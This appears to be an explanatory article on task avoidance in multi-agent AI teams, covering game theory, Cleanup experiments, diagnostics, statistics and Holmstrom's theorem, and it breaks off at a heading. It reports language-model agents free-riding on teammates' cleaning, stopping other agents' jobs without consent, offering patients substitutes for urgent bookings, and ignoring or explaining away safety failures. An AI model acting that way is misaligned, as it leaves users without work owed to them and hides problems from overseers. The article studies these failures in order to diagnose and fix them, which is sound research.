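# Quotas, Prices and Norms Against Task Avoidance in Teams of Learning Agents

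## What task avoidance is and how it arises

Task avoidance occurs when a team fails to do a necessary task that it could do, because each member prefers other work or waits for someone else. Social scientists have studied the problem in human groups for decades. It now also matters for teams of software agents, which are programs that choose their own actions to pursue a goal, because developers increasingly let these agents divide the work among themselves.

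In one project, three agents share three steps, all of which must be done for the project to succeed. The first step is worth 5 points and takes 4 units of time, the second is worth 4 and takes 2, and the third is worth 1 and takes 4, which gives 1.25, 2 and 0.25 points per unit of time. An agent that chooses by this rate will prefer the second step, then the first, and avoid the third. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave this project, among others, to teams of language models. Some of them put off the step with the lowest rate, waiting for a teammate to take it.

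*Quotas, Prices and Norms Against Task Avoidance in Teams of Learning Agents* formally defines a failure it calls competitive task avoidance. Each mandatory task j has a positive reward r_j and a positive cost c_j, and its attractiveness is the ratio p_j = r_j / c_j. In every round up to a deadline, each agent picks at most one task. Avoidance has occurred if some assignment of agents to tasks would have covered all the mandatory ones, but at least one task with less than the highest attractiveness was never chosen.

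The requirement that a full assignment exists rules out teams that are too small or not able enough. But the definition depends only on the outcome. If two agents claim the same step through a misunderstanding and leave a less attractive one unclaimed, that also counts as avoidance, even though neither agent meant to avoid it. The choice of a ratio is also debatable, since the first step ranks above the second by raw points. Points per unit of time are the better guide if an agent can use the time it saves, but in this experiment each agent could hold only one step at a time. The third step ranks last by either measure, so the choice makes no difference here.

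### Free-riding, waiting and competing

A job can go undone for several reasons, and the payoffs differ in ways that matter for the remedy.

Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. The usual way to study it in the laboratory is the public goods game. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the game's standard parameters. Four players get 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally, so each token put in returns 0.4 to the player who contributed it and 1.6 to the group as a whole. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32. If one contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24. A player gains 0.6 for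 each token kept, whatever the others do, but if all four keep everything, each ends with the original 20.

Waiting for a volunteer is different because one contribution is enough. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, give the example of a broken traffic signal on a busy road. Any driver could report it, a second call adds nothing, and each driver may assume that another has already phoned. An agent in this position would gladly act if it knew nobody else would, but it doesn't want to spend effort on a job that someone else would have done.

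When agents compete for the better job, the other can go undone even if no agent is idle. Suppose one job has a reward of 4 and another has a reward of 1, and agents that choose the same job split its reward. Two agents will both choose the better job, since half of 4 is more than 1, and nobody will do the other. Adding agents helps in this case. If four agents are already on the better job, a fifth would get only 0.8 there, so it does better on the other job.

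In the three-step project, agents compete for the good steps and wait for someone else to take the bad one. If they all have a stake in the project's success, whoever takes the bad step benefits the others. That agent gives up 4 units of time and also the better step it could have had instead.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The standard model of waiting comes from sociology. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which n players decide separately whether to do a job. If at least one does it, everyone receives a benefit b. Each player who does it loses c, which is smaller than b, even if others do it too.

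Suppose every agent abstains with the same probability q. Volunteering yields b − c for certain. Abstaining yields b unless all n − 1 others abstain too, so its expected value is b(1 − q^(n−1)). In a symmetric equilibrium, where all agents behave alike and none can gain by changing its own behaviour, these must be equal; if they were not, every agent would switch to the better option. Setting them equal gives

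q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

and because the job stays undone only when all n agents abstain, the probability of that is

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

With a cost one quarter of the benefit, the formulas give these values:

| Agents | Each abstains | Job stays undone | Average number of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 71% | 18% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 86% | 21% | 1.4 |

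So adding agents makes failure more likely, up to a limit of c/b, which is 25% here. The team also wastes effort, since on average about one and a half agents volunteer for a job that needs one. Each agent's expected payoff is b − c, the same as if it did the job itself every time.

Agents would do much better by taking turns. In *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, Archetti (2009) applies the model to animals that warn each other of predators and notes that with perfect alternation, each member volunteers only once in n rounds. With five agents, b = 1 and c = 0.25, the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.95. Taking turns is also an equilibrium, but the agents have to know whose turn it is, and the basic game gives them no way to decide this.

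In laboratory experiments, people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the formula predicts, but cases with no volunteer became rarer, contrary to the formula (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017, *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*). *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern across the experimental literature. Goeree and colleagues explain this pattern by adding random noise to people's choices.

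Another explanation, from Bergstrom and colleagues, is that some people want to be the one who helps. They let participants give up $1 or $4 to help a group member who had missed out on a $10 bonus, and recorded who stepped forward as soon as they could. Between 15% and 36% did, with the lowest share when helping was expensive and anonymous. Another 15% to 38% were "last-resort" types, willing to help only if nobody else would. If 15% of people always step forward, the chance that a group contains none of them falls from 72% in a pair to 20% in a group of ten, so a modest share of eager volunteers is enough to reverse the effect of group size. A team built from copies of one language model may well lack this variety.

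In a direct test, language models volunteered less as the cost rose. In *CoopShift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play the volunteer's dilemma for 200 rounds, using seven model families at three stages of training. As c/b rose from 0.125 to 0.875, volunteering fell from 81% to 70% among models fresh from initial training on text, and from 46% to 34% among models at the last stage, after further training on preferences or rewards. The formula also predicts a fall, but its rate at 0.875 is far lower, with each agent volunteering at most 12.5% of the time, whatever the size of the team. Some of this gap is to be expected, because repeated play gives agents reasons to cooperate that a one-round formula leaves out.

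The formula also fits the three-step project only loosely. Huang and colleagues had their agents speak in a fixed order over five rounds, each seeing what the earlier speakers had claimed. The last speaker in the last round therefore knows whether anyone else has claimed the bad step. If no one has, and it values success more than avoiding the step, it should take it.

### The Cleanup game

Many experiments on trained agents use the same simulated game, Cleanup, which *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) introduced. Several agents, usually five, move around a small grid with an orchard at one end and a river at the other. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each time step until the river is saturated, and the dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow. In the version used for training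 in that paper, growth falls linearly from its maximum in a clean river to zero once waste covers 32% of it. Training episodes begin with a saturated river and an empty orchard, so no agent earns anything until one of them cleans.

Cleaning earns no points and takes time away from eating. The river and the orchard are apart, so an agent cannot eat while it cleans, and the apples that its work produces go to whichever agents are in the orchard. Some versions also deduct points for cleaning. In the one that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes, each use of the cleaning beam deducts 1 point, the value of one apple, so scores from different versions are not comparable. The 2018 version also gives agents a beam for fining each other, which takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

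Hughes and colleagues measured the incentives by having 120 people play in groups of five. They counted a player as a cleaner if the player spent at least 76 of an episode's 2,000 steps cleaning. When all five were cleaners, each ate 372 apples on average. A player who left the work to four cleaners ate 466. When nobody counted as a cleaner, the average was 110, and a lone cleaner ate 150.

The gap between 466 and 372 is the temptation to free-ride. The gap between 150 and 110 means that cleaning alone was still better than having everyone shirk, which is less expected. In a public goods game the lone contributor does worst of all, so Cleanup looks more like a volunteer's dilemma near the point where nobody cleans. These averages come from people who chose their own roles, so the comparison is rougher than one from a payoff table, and a version with a penalty for cleaning could easily reverse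 it.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reduces the game to text. Four language-model agents read the rules and choose each round whether to harvest or clean. Harvesters share the apples, cleaners get nothing that round, and the common resource deteriorates if too few agents clean. When agents without deceptive instructions could send each other messages, some groups earned less in total than without messages, because they cleaned more than necessary and left apples unpicked.

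### Agents that train and agents that read

These two versions of Cleanup involve quite different kinds of learning agent, meaning any agent whose behaviour changes with experience.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries actions and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the numerical weights of its neural network to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. Each agent that Hughes and colleagues trained had its own network and learned from 100 million time steps. Such an agent is not told the rules, so a payment for cleaning can change its behaviour only if it happens to clean and receives the payment often enough for the weights to shift. Without such a payment, the agent gets little reward for cleaning, because the apples arrive later and mostly go to others. The training also discounts delayed rewards by 1% per step, so an apple eaten 100 steps after the cleaning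 counts for about 37% as much as one eaten immediately. According to Hughes and colleagues, most such algorithms do not learn to cooperate in Cleanup at all. When the whole team shares one reward, training can instead produce a lazy agent, which does little because it receives the reward whether or not it works.

A prompted agent is a language model with fixed weights that responds to the text it is given. An announced rule can affect its behavior in the first round, without trial and error. The rule's effect depends on how the model interprets it, and perhaps on whether anything enforces it. Huang and colleagues report that warnings and instructions to behave fairly were often not enough when nothing in the environment enforced them.

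Prompted agents can still learn within an interaction, from the record of earlier rounds or from their own notes. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put teams of five identical language models through five trials of a Cleanup variant with hidden rules about which tools remove which waste. The models' weights stayed fixed, and between trials each agent kept only a record of its observations and a short list of lessons it had written. For nearly all eight models tested, cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents as the trials went on. One agent noted, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

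Concentration alone could be a sensible division of labour, and for two of the models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, both cleaning and earnings stayed high. Four others, including GPT-6-Sol, cleaned less in later trials and earned less, so prompted agents, like trained ones, can learn to shirk from experience. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents saw only their own apples, so they credited good trials to harvesting and overlooked the cleaning that made them possible. Liu and colleagues found a related pattern across six games, including the volunteer's dilemma. Letting agents see the last forty rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 11 percentage points on average in models at the last stage of training, but by about 1 point in models that had completed only their initial training.

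The distinction is not permanent, since developers can train a language model further on the results of its own interactions. But it limits how far the results of one kind of experiment apply to the other. A payment that works after millions of steps of reinforcement may have no effect when it is only described in a prompt. Similarly, an instruction that a language model follows at once can't be used with an agent that doesn't process language.

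### Quotas, prices and norms

A mechanism is a rule, set in advance, that determines who works and who gets what based on what agents do or report. A quota requires each agent to do a minimum of unattractive work, or caps its share of the attractive work. A quota that agents meet by taking turns on a fixed schedule is a rotation. A price is the size of a side payment, a transfer of reward or resources to the agent that does the unattractive task. A norm is a shared expectation about who should do what, upheld by approval, reputation, penalties or the agents' own preferences. Huang and colleagues name all three as possible remedies for task avoidance but do not test them, so the evidence on how well they work comes mainly from Cleanup and related experiments.

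## Detecting avoidance and finding its cause

An undone job looks the same whether the agents avoided it, misunderstood whose it was or could not do it. The cause matters because neither a payment nor a quota helps a team that cannot do the job. A developer needs to measure which work is neglected, then run experiments to separate the possible causes.

### What to measure

Coverage, the share of necessary tasks that the team completes by the deadline, is more informative than a record of success or failure. A three-step project with one step missing has failed, but its coverage is 67%. Coverage alone does not distinguish a team that misses the same step every time from one that misses a different step each time, and these teams have different problems. The record should therefore also include which tasks stayed undone and how unattractive they were.

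Measuring time to completion identifies teams that do the bad job only after everyone has waited for someone else. Runs that never finish have no completion time, and leaving them out of the average can mislead. Suppose teams have five rounds, and one team finishes in round 1 once and fails twice, while another finishes in round 3 all three times. Averaging only the completed runs gives 1 and 3, so the team that usually fails looks faster. Counting each failed run as "more than 5" and taking the median ranks the teams correctly.

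An agent can also accept an unattractive job and then do an easier one instead, so quality needs its own measure. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulates a clinic in which each patient has a language-model agent and the calendar is already full. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move a routine appointment, find that patient a new time and notify them. The paper counts a success only if the urgent patient got an appointment before the deadline and the displaced patient got a new one.

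Many agents that failed this test had responded to the patient but left the necessary job undone. Among patients who explained everything in one call and still missed their deadline, agents running Claude Opus 5 had booked 75% for a later day, which avoided moving another patient. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 had offered 53% of theirs something else, such as a place on a waiting list or advice on self-care. Counting the patients dealt with would not have revealed either problem. Reluctance to disturb other patients may explain this behavior as well as reluctance to do the extra work.

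The last thing to measure is how the team spreads the burden. Guo and colleagues use the effective number of cleaners,

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²),

where each s is one agent's share of the waste that the team clears. It equals 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if a single agent does everything. If one agent does 60% and the others 10% each, it is 2.5. The period matters here. Five agents that take turns have an effective number of 1 in each round but 5 over five rounds, so a figure for one round cannot distinguish a fair rotation from one agent doing all the work.

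Comparing each agent's earnings with its share of the work can reveal avoidance that total output hides. In one team of GPT-6-Luna agents, an agent ate 39 apples in a trial without entering the river, while a teammate cleared 49 cells of waste and ate none. When Guo and colleagues put five different models in one team, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning and its share of the work grew. The team gathered more apples than any single-model team except the one made up of copies of Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude earned far less than it did in that team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

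Judged by coverage alone, that team is a success. But it will last only as long as the cleaner keeps cleaning under this arrangement, and a learning agent may not do so for long. In a second game, where an orchard needs time to regrow, the same model stopped limiting its harvest once the other agents had stripped the trees.

### The three-step experiment

The experiment that gave competitive task avoidance its name measured coverage and completion time, but not quality. Huang and colleagues prompted three agents to be energetic, self-confident and reward-seeking, and to consider the system's interest. In each of five rounds, the agents took turns to claim one step or pass. A fourth agent summarised the round but did not intervene. The project succeeded if any round ended with each of the three steps claimed by exactly one agent. No agent carried out the steps, so the experiment tested only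 whether agents would sign up for undesirable work.

The researchers varied the steps' rewards and times, and whether the prompt warned that the system would fail if any step remained unassigned after round 5. They ran each of the six conditions three times.

| Condition | Points and time for each step | Points per unit of time | Gap between best and worst | Warning | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
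| C1 | 5 in 4, 4 in 2, 4 in 4 | 1.25, 2, 1 | 1.0 | No | 2 of 3 |
| C2 | 10 in 15, 15 in 15, 15 in 10 | 0.67, 1, 1.5 | 0.83 | No | 1 of 3 |
| C3 | Same as C1 | 1.25, 2, 1 | 1.0 | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| C4 | Same as C2 | 0.67, 1, 1.5 | 0.83 | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| C5 | 5 in 4, 4 in 2, 1 in 4 | 1.25, 2, 0.25 | 1.75 | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| C6 | 5 in 4, 1 in 4, 1 in 4 | 1.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.0 | Yes | 3 of 3 |

C3 and C5 make the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the reward for the third step, which is 4 in C3 and 1 in C5. Failures rise from one in C3 to two in C5, as one would expect if agents avoid work because the reward is low.

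Huang and colleagues describe C5 and C6 as more unfair, either because the gap between the best and worst step is larger or because there are more bad steps. The number of bad steps may matter more than the gap. C3 and C6 both have a gap of 1.0, but one run failed in C3 and all three failed in C6. C5 has the largest gap, but its runs failed less often than those in C6.

Projects with more bad steps might fail more often even if the agents become no more reluctant. If there is a 50% chance that some agent takes a given bad step, independently of the others, a project with one bad step fails in 50% of runs and a project with two fails in 75%.

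But the bad steps in C6 also earn only 0.25 points per unit of time, while the worst step in C3 earns 1, so the low rate itself could be responsible. A better test would compare steps earning 2, 2 and 1 with steps earning 2, 1 and 1, which have the same gap and worst rate and differ only in the number of worst steps.

### How many runs are enough

These findings rest on only three runs per condition. If a project fails in all three, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from 29% to 100%. If it never fails, the interval runs from 0% to 71%. The results of C4 and C6, the best and worst conditions, are therefore compatible with the same underlying failure rate.

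Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the failures between two conditions at least as unevenly as observed. With three runs per condition, the most uneven result possible is no failures in one and three in the other, for which the test gives a probability of 0.10. No comparison between two of the six conditions could therefore have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

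Pooling conditions strengthens the evidence a little. Five of the six runs in C5 and C6 failed, against one of the six in C3 and C4. All twelve runs had the warning. Of the 924 ways to choose which six of the twelve fail, 37 put at least five failures in C5 and C6, so a split this uneven in that direction has a 4% probability by chance. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a two-sided p of about 0.08. Even this overstates the evidence somewhat if the choice of what to pool came after seeing the results.

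The evidence that the warning itself had an effect is even weaker. Three of the six runs without it (C1 and C2) failed, compared with one of the six runs with it (C3 and C4), and the same test gives p = 0.55.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the probability of failure "escalates dramatically" when tasks become very unequal. This may well be right, but the experiment is much better evidence that such failures occur than of how often or why they do. The agents were also prompted to seek rewards, so the rates might be lower in a team without that instruction.

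Anyone testing a remedy needs far more runs. Suppose a project fails 50% of the time and the remedy might reduce this to 25%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that four experiments out of five would detect a real difference of this size at the 0.05 level. An approximate formula for the number of runs in each condition is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and 7.85 follows from the chosen error rates. Here it gives 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.0625, or about 55. A slightly different version of the formula gives 58, and Fisher's test, which is more cautious, needs about 65.

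The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. If the true rates were 83% and 17%, as in the pooled comparison above, about a dozen runs per condition would be enough. Distinguishing 50% from 40% would take nearly 400 per condition. Cost is hardly an obstacle for a project this small, since sixty runs of three agents over five rounds come to at most 900 short turns, plus the summaries.

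Repeating one project more times does not show whether the result holds for other projects. By default, Paliskara and colleagues ran 20 episodes of each scenario with each type of team, and they used up to 25 scenarios in an environment, but their confidence intervals apply only to the scenarios they chose. Once a developer has enough runs to estimate the rate for one project, the next hundred runs would probably be more useful on different projects.

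### Specialisation or free-riding

The effective number of workers falls both when agents free-ride and when a team divides its labour well. *OpenSocialJax* shows how to tell these apart by also measuring the total amount of work and what the team earns.

Guo and colleagues ran their five trials, each of up to 400 steps, on three configurations of the game for each model. The river was fully polluted again at the start of every trial, so the need for cleaning did not shrink across trials. They compared the second trial with the fifth because agents spent much of the first trial working out which tools removed which waste.

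In the seven models whose cleaning became more concentrated, total cleaning and earnings went different ways.

| Model | Total cleaning by the last trial | Earnings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High, with a slight decline | Held or rose | Specialisation |
| Gemma 4 31B | High | Held or rose | Specialisation |
| GPT-6-Sol | Noticeably lower | Fell | Free-riding |
| GPT-6-Luna | Noticeably lower | Fell | Free-riding |
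| Qwen3.8-27B | Noticeably lower | Fell | Free-riding |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Noticeably lower | Fell | Free-riding |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Slightly lower | Fell | Unclear |

Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, is the exception. Its cleaning increased and spread to more agents, but apparently because the agents were slow to learn the tools at first. Its teams took an average of 324 steps to clear their first cell in the first trial, compared with 63 in later trials.

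Both extra measures are necessary. A team might clean less because it has learned how much cleaning is enough, in which case its earnings should not fall. Earnings can also fall for reasons unrelated to cleaning, such as agents getting in each other's way in the orchard. The free-riding explanation is strongest when cleaning and earnings fall together, as they did for four of the models.

GLM-5.3-Flash is harder to classify because its cleaning fell about as little as Claude's, but its earnings dropped. Its teams may have had a smaller margin, so that a small decline in cleaning reduced their earnings more. After the first trial, they ate their first apple at about step 153, compared with step 47 for Claude's teams.

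The agents' notes fit the classification. One Claude agent recorded which teammates were preparing the waste for removal and assigned itself to sweep up what they left. One GPT-6-Sol agent noted that it had eaten 44 apples while others cleaned, up from 12 in the previous trial, without clearing any waste itself. But notes can't replace a record of actions, since one GLM agent planned to clean part of the river early in the third trial and then cleared nothing.

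The declines are unlikely to be due to inability, because the software recorded what each agent had learned about the tools and showed the agent that record in every trial. An agent that could clean in the second trial could therefore still clean in the fifth.

Guo and colleagues also checked whether the game rewards avoidance. They gave each GPT-6-Luna agent a group-minded or selfish role and tried every mix, from no group-minded agents to five. A selfish agent earned more than a group-minded one when its four teammates were group-minded, but less when all four were selfish, because then hardly anyone cleaned. Human players' average scores in Cleanup followed the same pattern. If the group-minded role had earned more in every mix, selfish calculation would have been a poor explanation for undone work.

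The comparison also uses a small sample of three configurations per model, so it supports the distinction between the two patterns better than it supports a ranking of models.

### Inability

An agent may leave a job undone because it cannot do the job, or cannot do it in time. In the Cleanup variant, an agent can usually make a working tool by picking up two basic ones in the right order. Qwen3.5-4B needed about 21 pick-ups for each working tool, even after the first trial. A larger reward for cleaning would not have taught this model the recipes, at least not directly.

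The natural test is to give the job to one agent working alone, with the same tools and information. If the agent succeeds alone but fails in a team, the cause is not simply a lack of skill. However, the information needed for the job may have been split among the team's agents. In the clinic, some patients' facts arrived over several calls, which could go to different agents. Of the patients like this that Sonnet 5 missed, only 47% ever had all their facts with one agent. For Opus 5 the figure was 80%, so its agents more often had what they needed and still did not book the patient.

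Paliskara and colleagues raised the success rate there by telling every agent not to substitute anything for a same-day visit, to act on information that came through another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. The rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, so the models had been able to do most of the work they left undone. Both results also exceeded the 84.3% and 74.2% that a single agent serving all the patients achieved without these instructions.

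Technical faults can also look like avoidance. In the clinic, the software retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. When agents running GPT-5.6-terra could not message each other, this happened in 118 of 120 episodes, and 75 calls went to retired agents. Someone who saw only the missed appointments might have blamed the agents' priorities.

### Unclear duties

Agents may be willing and able to do a job but not know that it is theirs. Huang and colleagues tested this separately by asking a team for a report on a new coffee shop, with three levels of detail in the instructions. The clearest version named three sections, the middle one asked for an analysis of competitors and some pricing ideas based on it, and the vaguest asked for a general overview and strategy. Duplicated work was worst with the middle version, so making duties slightly clearer can increase duplication. Agents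 followed a clear division of labour and worked out their own when they had almost none, but when they had a partial one, their adjustments clashed with the roles they already had.

In a simulated software release, teams of agents did poorly because they lacked a shared list of priorities, rather than a leader. Four agents each had a correction to merge into shared code before a deadline, but there wasn't enough testing capacity for all four. Paliskara and colleagues found that the teams achieved about 80% of the value of the best possible plan, compared with 92% or 93% for a single agent acting for everyone. The teams often merged the less valuable corrections first. When the researchers told everyone the order of priority and added a leader that cut the last correction, the teams reached 97%. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the leader once they knew the order, and so did Sonnet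 5 agents if they were also told to drop the last correction.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) examines checking that the whole system is safe, a job that is easy to leave to others. The tasks included work on software for detecting sepsis and recommending news. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to look for safety failures, and more likely to ignore or explain away the problems that came up. Jones attributes much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when others could act instead.

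Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a document of safety requirements. Group chat and mutual criticism did not reliably help. The document did not assign the checking to anyone, so some of the trouble may have come from unclear requirements rather than from agents leaving the work to others.

### Failed coordination

A team can also fail when every agent is working. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) finds that the main difficulty for teams of language models is using their experts rather than identifying them. The teams tend to average expert and non-expert opinions, larger teams do so more, and teams that compromise more perform worse. Rewarding those agents for contributing more opinions would probably not help.

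To detect this kind of failure, a developer needs to know both how much effort the agents made and what it achieved. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace which actions made later ones possible and calculate the share of a team's effort that contributed to the outcome. They designed the measure for teams of 3 to 20 agents in a simulated fantasy world, where the best of four models completed 52% of the tasks. Common failures included confusion about roles, breakdowns in communication and plans that the team did not keep up. If all the agents are busy but only a small share of their effort is useful, that suggests poor coordination, whereas a team of avoiders would put little effort into the unattractive task.

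Sometimes one agent undoes another's work. In another of their environments, Paliskara and colleagues gave agents a shared computing budget and the power to stop each other's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so it could help the group, though not the user whose job was lost. An activity log would show that an agent had started these jobs, which rules out avoidance.

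### Stalling as teams grow

The same budget experiment provides the clearest evidence of inactivity in large teams. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent to manage their computing jobs overnight, and the budget could not cover all the jobs. Paliskara and colleagues found that in teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once. In teams of sixteen, the shares were 10% and 25%.

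The share of active agents can fall even when their number does not. The number rises slightly for GPT-5.6-sol, from about 3.3 to 4, and falls for Sonnet 5, from about 2.6 to 1.6. Either number would be enough if the team needed only one volunteer, but each agent here served a different user, so even with four active agents, twelve users had an agent that did nothing.

This differs slightly from task avoidance as the three-step project presents it. An agent that never acts may well be failing its own user, so it has no obvious gain from waiting. The neglected job was probably deciding whose work the budget should cover, which no user had asked any agent to do.

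The effect of a leader supports this reading. Paliskara and colleagues added an agent that had no jobs of its own and was there to direct the others. In some versions it alone could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version did better than the leaderless team at every team size. Teams whose leader was told to rank jobs by value also outperformed a single agent serving everyone when there were four or eight users, but not when there were sixteen.

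Across all episodes, low scores went with low participation and late starts, but especially with spending on jobs that never finished. The teams of different sizes also faced different scenarios, which may explain some of the change. A stricter test would keep the jobs and budget fixed and vary only the number of agents. In teams trained by reinforcement learning, inactivity may also come from a reward signal that barely reflects each agent's own work.

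### A diagnostic sequence

These causes can overlap, and reading transcripts is a sensible way to narrow them down. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) provides a checklist of 14 kinds of failure, grouped into poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Experts who applied it to the same transcripts largely agreed, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But a transcript records only what agents did and the reasons they gave, which may not be the real ones, so changing one condition at a time gives stronger evidence of the cause.

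A developer can reasonably start with the easiest checks, using the logs to see whether the agents were running, whether anyone started the job and whether someone else cancelled it. Next, one agent should attempt the job alone, with everything it needs. If it usually fails, the agent lacks the ability to do the job, and the developer should fix that before considering incentives.

If it succeeds, the developer can return to the full team and directly order a named agent to do the job. If the agent still does not do it, it may lack information or access within the team, or may be putting another instruction first. If the agent does the job, inability is no longer a good explanation. But the order makes the duty clear, settles who should act and removes the option of waiting all at once, so the result does not identify the cause.

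Weaker changes can distinguish these causes. The developer can state that the job is necessary and how it ranks against the others, without naming anyone to do it. If that is enough, the duties were unclear. If it is not, the agents can announce their choices in turn, so that each knows what remains. This should help agents that were choosing the same job by accident, but it may not help agents that prefer better work. In the three-step project, the agents spoke in turn and most of them had an explicit warning, but some still left the bad step unclaimed.

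The most direct test of avoidance is to change the rewards while keeping the work the same. If agents take the neglected job when its reward rises, and neglect a different job when its reward falls, they are responding to the reward. If they neglect the same job at any reward, the cause is more likely to be difficulty, unclear instructions or aversion to the work itself. Varying the number of agents then shows whether they are also waiting for each other to do the job.

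Each change needs a comparison with the unchanged team, over enough runs to detect the difference. Developers can easily forget this when they test a remedy only on projects that have already failed. If projects fail at random half the time, rerunning the failed ones without any remedy will appear to fix about half of them. Paliskara and colleagues accounted for this in an environment where agents placed group orders. Making agents read their messages before ordering rescued more failed orders than rerunning them did.

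## The theory of crediting individuals for a team's result

If agents neglect a job because its reward is too low, a developer can change how individual rewards depend on the team's result. Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1970s, mostly for firms and partnerships. Their best-known result is discouraging, but it rests on assumptions that often do not hold for teams of software agents.

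### Equal shares

*Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships* (Legros, 1989) uses an example in which two agents choose efforts a₁ and a₂ and together produce a₁ + a₂. An agent that makes effort a bears a cost of a²/2. Extra effort adds 1 to output per unit and has a marginal cost of a, so the team does best when both agents choose 1. Output is then 2 and total cost is 1, which leaves a surplus of 1.

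If the agents split the output equally, each keeps only half of what its effort adds. It therefore maximises a/2 − a²/2 and chooses 0.5. Output falls to 1, costs fall to 0.25, and the surplus is 0.75. Unequal shares give a smaller surplus. An agent with share s chooses effort s, so total output is 1 however the agents divide it, but costs are lowest when the shares are equal. If one agent owns everything, it exerts full effort, the other does nothing, and the surplus is only 0.5.

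The loss grows with the size of the team. With n agents and equal shares, each agent chooses an effort of 1/n, so total output stays at 1 regardless of n. The surplus is (2n − 1)/n² of its maximum, which is 75% for two agents, 36% for five and 19% for ten.

The agents still do some work. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026) applies this theory to software agents that share a system's success but bear their own computing costs, and describes the classical prediction as "universal shirking". That description is correct for the public goods game, where players get back less than one token for each token they contribute. In the example here, the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, so even a small share of the output makes some effort worthwhile.

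### Holmstrom's theorem

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied whether a designer can do better with bonuses and fines. Border's (2004) lecture notes of the same title state the main result and prove it in full.

The theorem concerns a team of at least two agents, each of which can choose any level of effort from zero up. Output x rises smoothly with every agent's effort, without increasing returns. Each agent cares only about its payment minus its cost of effort, and this cost rises smoothly at a rate that never falls. The efficient efforts, which maximise output minus total cost, are all positive and leave a positive surplus. Finally, only total output is observable, so the payment to agent i is some function s_i(x). Payments may be negative, but they must satisfy budget balance:

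s₁(x) + … + s_n(x) = x for every x.

Under these assumptions, no budget-balanced rule makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium.

An agent chooses the efficient effort only if its payment rises by 1 for each extra unit of output. For all n agents to do so, total payments would have to rise by n, but there is only 1 more to pay out. Border points out that this calculus argument covers only smooth payment rules, not those with sudden bonuses or cut-offs.

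The full proof closes this gap, as the two-agent example shows. Suppose one agent cuts its effort from 1 to 0.9. It saves (1 − 0.81)/2 = 0.095, and output falls from 2 to 1.9. To deter this, the rule must pay that agent at least 0.095 less when output is 1.9. But the other agent could have caused the same drop, so the rule must also cut its payment by at least 0.095. Total payments would then have to fall by at least 0.19, while output falls by only 0.1.

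The problem disappears if the team can give up some of its output. In Border's version of the remedy, each agent receives a fixed payment greater than its own cost if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. In the example, each could receive 0.9 if output reaches 2. An agent then earns 0.4 after costs by working fully, and loses the whole payment if it reduces its effort at all. An outside party keeps the remaining 0.2, or everything if output falls short, and does not have to monitor anyone. Holmstrom concludes that firms which partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships, because an owner can run a scheme that does not pay the agents all of the output.

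The threat has to be credible, though. If output comes to 1.9, both agents would rather split it than hand it to the outsider, and if they expect to renegotiate, they lose the incentive to reach 2. Legros doubts that partners would give up their claim, and notes that real partnerships generally share all their profit. An outsider that could interfere with the work would also gain by doing so, since it would receive 1.9 after a near miss and only 0.2 after a success.

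The scheme also has a bad equilibrium in which neither agent works. If one does nothing, the other would have to supply both units of effort, at a cost of 2, to earn 0.9, so it does nothing either. Agents that learn by trial and error could easily get stuck there, because they earn nothing until their combined effort reaches the target.

### When the theorem does not apply

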